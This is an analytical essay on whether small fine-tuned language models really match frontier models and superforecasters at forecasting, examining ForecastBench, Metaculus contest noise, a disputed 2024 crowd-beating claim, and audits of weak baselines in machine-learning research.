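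ForecastBench belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The leaderboard converts a Brier score $B$, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

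$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50 before any adjustment. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), Foresight V3 scored 67.7 in early July and the median superforecaster, in first place, scored 69.3. These scores are equivalent to Brier scores of roughly 0.104 and 0.094. Only two AI systems ranked between them. Foresight V3 runs on a single graphics processor.

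The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives the organisers' view from later that month. The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy with the superforecasters was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute published no such figure for Foresight V3. A p-value of 0.14 doesn't establish equality, and the institute warns that many of the intervals overlap. The superforecasters also last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions.

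A bigger difficulty in comparing small and large models is that this leaderboard lets entrants use nearly anything, including tools, extra context, fine-tuning and ensembles. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, retrieves recent news, runs several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Torchcast, which held the top three places on a preliminary leaderboard, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. A small model's high rank among such systems is impressive, but the ranking doesn't show how much the model's weights contributed.

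ForecastBench supplies the price of each market question as it stood ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on these questions and calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. In August 2026 that score was an index of 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored lower, at 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

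Access to the market price improved the baseline models' scores by about 16 points on market questions, which make up half of the overall index. That difference would shift an overall score by about 8 points, five times the gap between Foresight V3 and the superforecasters. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so two of them could differ on the leaderboard because one model stays closer to the price, which a fine-tuned model could well learn to do.

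Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, after a correction for the number of tests. None did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters convincingly passed an uncorrected test. Foresight V3's 67.7 can't be compared directly with the 70.9 for copying the price, because it is an overall score from a different month and the scale changes over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions, for example, fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the rest of the question pool had become harder, although their forecasts and the outcomes had not changed.

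### Mantic's system and Mantic's fine-tunes

Mantic has the best contest record of any developer in the published comparisons, but most of that record provides little evidence about fine-tuning. It first entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and AI systems, in the summer of 2025. That autumn it beat the community forecast and most of the professional forecasters. Thinking Machines Lab notes in the March 2026 post that Mantic achieved these results using commercial models without fine-tuning.

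In spring 2026 Mantic's entry came fourth in FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament for bots, with an average of 16.0 points per question (95% interval 11.7 to 20.3). The averages of the top ten bots, from 13.2 to 18.9, all fall within that interval, so their order could easily have been different. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Mantic's system and one other AI system finished ahead of every human in the Metaculus Cup that summer.

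The fine-tune of Inkling 2 Small that Mantic presented in November cannot have produced the summer result, because its base model has a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026 and the summer contest was already well under way in August. The earlier fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b could have played a part, since it made up 40% of the best ensemble in Mantic's own experiments, but its published test used only past questions. No outside result has yet appeared for either fine-tune separate from the system around it.

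How much the system around a model adds is fairly well established. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament, the five best bots built on GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question, a gain as large as the difference between many models. The ten best-placed bot makers who answered a survey the following spring all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final ensembles. If a developer entered a fine-tune inside an elaborate system and won, the result would show that the combination works. The developer would still need a second entry, with a frontier model in the same system, to show what the fine-tune added.

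Metaculus already runs nearly the right kind of test. In spring 2026 it entered 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt and most differing only in the model. The best, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, averaged 11.3 points against the others (interval 7.2 to 15.5), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort averaged 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5). GPT-5.1 at its standard setting scored 4.6. In all eight pairs that compared a model at two reasoning settings, the version that reasoned more did better, which is independent evidence that reasoning effort can greatly affect a frontier baseline's score. If a small fine-tuned model ran on the same terms, its result would mostly reflect its weights.

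### How little one season settles

Short contests are very noisy. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) puts the Metaculus Cup at about fifty questions a season and describes people and AI systems as statistically tied. People came first and second in the spring contest, and an AI system came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives the summer standings on 20 August, when Mantic's system was fifth with 533 points, behind two people with 621 and 588. It had overtaken both by the end of the contest.

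A rough idea of the noise comes from FutureEval. Mantic's average there had a margin of about 4.3 points either way over 293 questions. With fifty questions and the same variability, the margin would be about 10 points, nearly twice the spread between the first and tenth bots. (The Cup scores forecasts somewhat differently, so this is only a guide.)

FutureEval also compares a team of ten bots with ten professional forecasters, the Pros. The spring 2026 design avoids two traps. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so lucky results during selection did not raise a bot's score in the comparison. It also hid the Pros' forecasts, so no bot could copy them. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. A score of −2 means that the bot team's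 probability was about 2% lower than the Pros'.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −0.26 on average, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −6.5 to 6.0. Either the Pros or the bots could therefore be better by enough to matter, and the p-value does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the two teams are equal.

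Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7. Reaching that would take around 20 times as many questions as the summer season had, or six to seven times as many as the 99 in spring, when the scores varied less. Metaculus runs about three seasons a year.

Earlier seasons show how reading a trend into such scores could mislead. The bots' score fell from −8.9 at the end of 2024 to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, even though their underlying models were improving. Based on the published intervals, that drop is only about 1.7 standard errors. The later rise from −20.0 to −1.25 in spring 2026 is nearly four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The last step, from −1.25 to −0.26, had a p-value of 0.784. One contest can therefore reveal a large change, but showing that a small model is slightly ahead of a large one requires either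 a very big contest or several that agree.

The size of a bot team also affects its score. All 274 bots combined scored −12.1 against the Pros in the summer, far worse than the ten best. A fine-tuned model that beats "the average AI forecaster" may therefore have beaten mostly weak entries.

### The better-than-crowd claim of 2024

The best-known failed claim in AI forecasting dates from September 2024, when Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, claimed that their forecasting bot was more accurate than the crowd on Metaculus. The bot was a commercial model with a search tool and a prompt, not a fine-tuned model, but the comparison had several of the weaknesses common in claims about fine-tuned models.

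| Forecaster | Brier score, 177 questions |
|---|---|
| Bot, after recalibration | 0.0934 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| Bot, as it answered | 0.0999 |

Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065, which turned a deficit of 0.0047 against the crowd into a lead of 0.0018. The crowd's forecasts got no such correction, though combined forecasts like these may well need one. Improving the crowd's score by 0.0018 would have erased the lead. Most of the fine-tuning comparisons also don't recalibrate the frontier model.

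The lead was also tiny compared with the test's standard error. With a paired standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error on 177 questions is 0.015, eight times the lead. The standard deviation would be lower if the bot and the crowd mostly agreed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's live test implies 0.07 for a model that saw market prices, but even at that value the lead would be only a third of a standard error.

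Danny Halawi, a researcher who had helped build an earlier forecasting system, posted an informal re-test the same month, in which the bot's advantage did not hold on another set of questions. Critics also found two ways the original test could have leaked answers. The model's training data may have included events after its assumed cutoff, and the search engine sometimes misdated articles, so a page written after an event could pass a filter meant to exclude it.

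An informal re-test on different questions is weak evidence by itself because scores vary so much between question sets. The original figures are stronger evidence against the claim, since they show that it depended on a one-sided correction and a lead well within the noise. Most of the leads examined here could be checked in the same way, without rerunning any models.

A later claim fared better under scrutiny, partly because its developers had checked it more thoroughly themselves. *AIA Forecaster* reported a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against a superforecaster median of 0.111. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. They then ran a live test against market prices on 64 questions, which they said were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The claim of parity with superforecasters remains unproven, though nobody has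 shown it to be wrong.

### Audits of weak baselines

Single cases can't show how often such claims fail. A few researchers have reviewed groups of papers and counted the failures, but most of these reviews cover other areas of machine learning and examine claims about accuracy rather than calibration.

A similar problem appeared earlier in research on recommender systems, which predict what a customer will want to buy or watch. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to re-run 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and succeeded with seven. Simple, older methods, when properly tuned, often beat six of those seven. The developers of the new methods had tuned their own work carefully but left the older methods near their default settings. Comparing a trained fine-tune with a frontier model given a borrowed prompt is unfair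 in much the same way.

A year later, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-examined methods that teach a network to place similar images close together. Papers had reported large gains over methods from a decade or more earlier. Some of these papers had also switched to a stronger network, and some had chosen their settings using the test results. When all the methods used the same network and were tuned equally, the old and new ones performed about equally well. The audit did not measure how often individual papers' claims failed, but it suggests that unequal comparisons can produce years of apparent progress in a field.

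The largest count comes from physics, where McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Treating the 76 as a sample from a larger literature gives an interval of about 69% to 87%. They looked for two faults. Some papers compared speeds at different levels of accuracy, for instance a quick approximate network with a conventional solver set to far greater precision. Others chose a conventional solver much slower than the best available.

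In a 2025 essay, the closest to the present subject, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on training language models by reinforcement learning, three of which used the model's own confidence as a reward. They compared the accuracy that each paper reported for the model before reinforcement learning with the model maker's official figure or the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and did not rerun the models themselves. In most of the seven papers, the reported baseline was much too low. In several, the trained model scored worse than the original model did when properly tested.

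One example is a paper on training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to the right answer. It reported that the untrained model scored about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gained 21.4 points after training with purely random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

A reader commenting on the essay reasonably objected that the two figures for the untrained model came from different test software, and that better software might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points as well. The gain would then be real and only the reported scores too low. The reader also found the 49% believable because the model's makers had reported 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that the makers' number was for the full MATH dataset, not the 500-problem version, and pointed to two other papers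 with baselines of 63.6% and 64.8% on the same 500 problems. They agreed that testing every model the same way would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

The arithmetic partly supports Chandak and colleagues. If the software had lowered both versions' scores by 15 points, the true scores would be about 86% for the model trained on random rewards and about 93% for the one trained on correct answers. Both are implausibly high for a model of this size and date. So some of the gain was probably an artefact, though nobody can tell how much without the trained models. The reader finally described the papers' conclusions as insufficiently supported rather than wrong, which is fair. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model that sees no worked examples with an official baseline that does.

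Hochlehnert and colleagues ran trained and untrained models on the same software with repeated seeds, so the objection about software doesn't apply to their own re-tests. Most of the small models trained by reinforcement learning showed no significant gain. Supervised fine-tuning generalised more reliably to new problems, so these results don't justify distrusting all fine-tuning.

### Why those rates do not carry over

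Nobody seems to have measured how often published calibration comparisons between small fine-tunes and frontier models hold up when re-tested. The nearest results are the reversals that Yang and colleagues found under accuracy control and the format share in Lyu's study of answer extraction. These show how far a result can change under a different analysis, but not what share of published claims turned out to be false.

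Even if an auditor repeated the five published comparisons, the share of such claims that hold up would be hard to estimate. If three of the five held up, the 95% interval would run from 23% to 88%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take close to a hundred comparisons. Rates from the other audits can't be used instead because those audits differ too much in what they counted.

| Audit | Papers or models counted | What counted against them | Result |
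|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 methods that could be rerun, out of 18 | Simple tuned methods often did better | 6 of 7 |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver | The baseline was weak | 60 of 76 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 7 widely shared papers | The reported baseline was too low | Most of 7 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Small models trained by reinforcement learning | No significant gain on re-test | Most |

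One problem is that auditors tend to choose papers that they already suspect or that have attracted attention. Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had been popular on social media. Several of these reported improvements from random rewards or no rewards at all, and such surprising results are more likely than average to be mistaken. Suppose that 60 of 200 papers in a field have a serious flaw, and that an auditor examines half of the flawed papers but only a tenth of the sound ones. The audit will cover 30 flawed papers and 14 sound ones, so the flaw rate among the audited papers will be 68%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

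McGreivy and Hakim's review is less exposed to this, because they searched a literature systematically. But their 79% is a rate of weak baselines, and a weak baseline does not make a claim false. If a paper reports a lead $L$ and the baseline's score is worse than it should be by $u$, the lead under a fair comparison is

$$L_{\text{fair}} = L-u$$

The claim fails only if $u$ is larger than $L$. Changing the prompt can lower the frontier model's calibration error by 0.05, which would eliminate the lead of Turtel and colleagues' model over o1 but only half of Foresight-32B's lead over GPT-5. An audit that recorded only "weak baseline" would count both comparisons as failures.

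Calibration comparisons also have a noise floor, which can make a published lead smaller than the true one. The accuracy audits had no equivalent problem. An auditor would also have to determine whether each claim compares the models as shipped or after equal effort to calibrate them, because recalibrating the frontier model can refute only the second kind of claim.

The recommender audit suggests how to re-test calibration claims properly. It gave the old methods the same tuning as the new ones, and the equivalent here is to fit a recalibration map to the frontier model's forecasts. Igoe and colleagues have run that control, but only in tests of their own fine-tunes. Nobody will know whether their result is typical until other developers release their forecasts for each question, so that someone else can fit the map.
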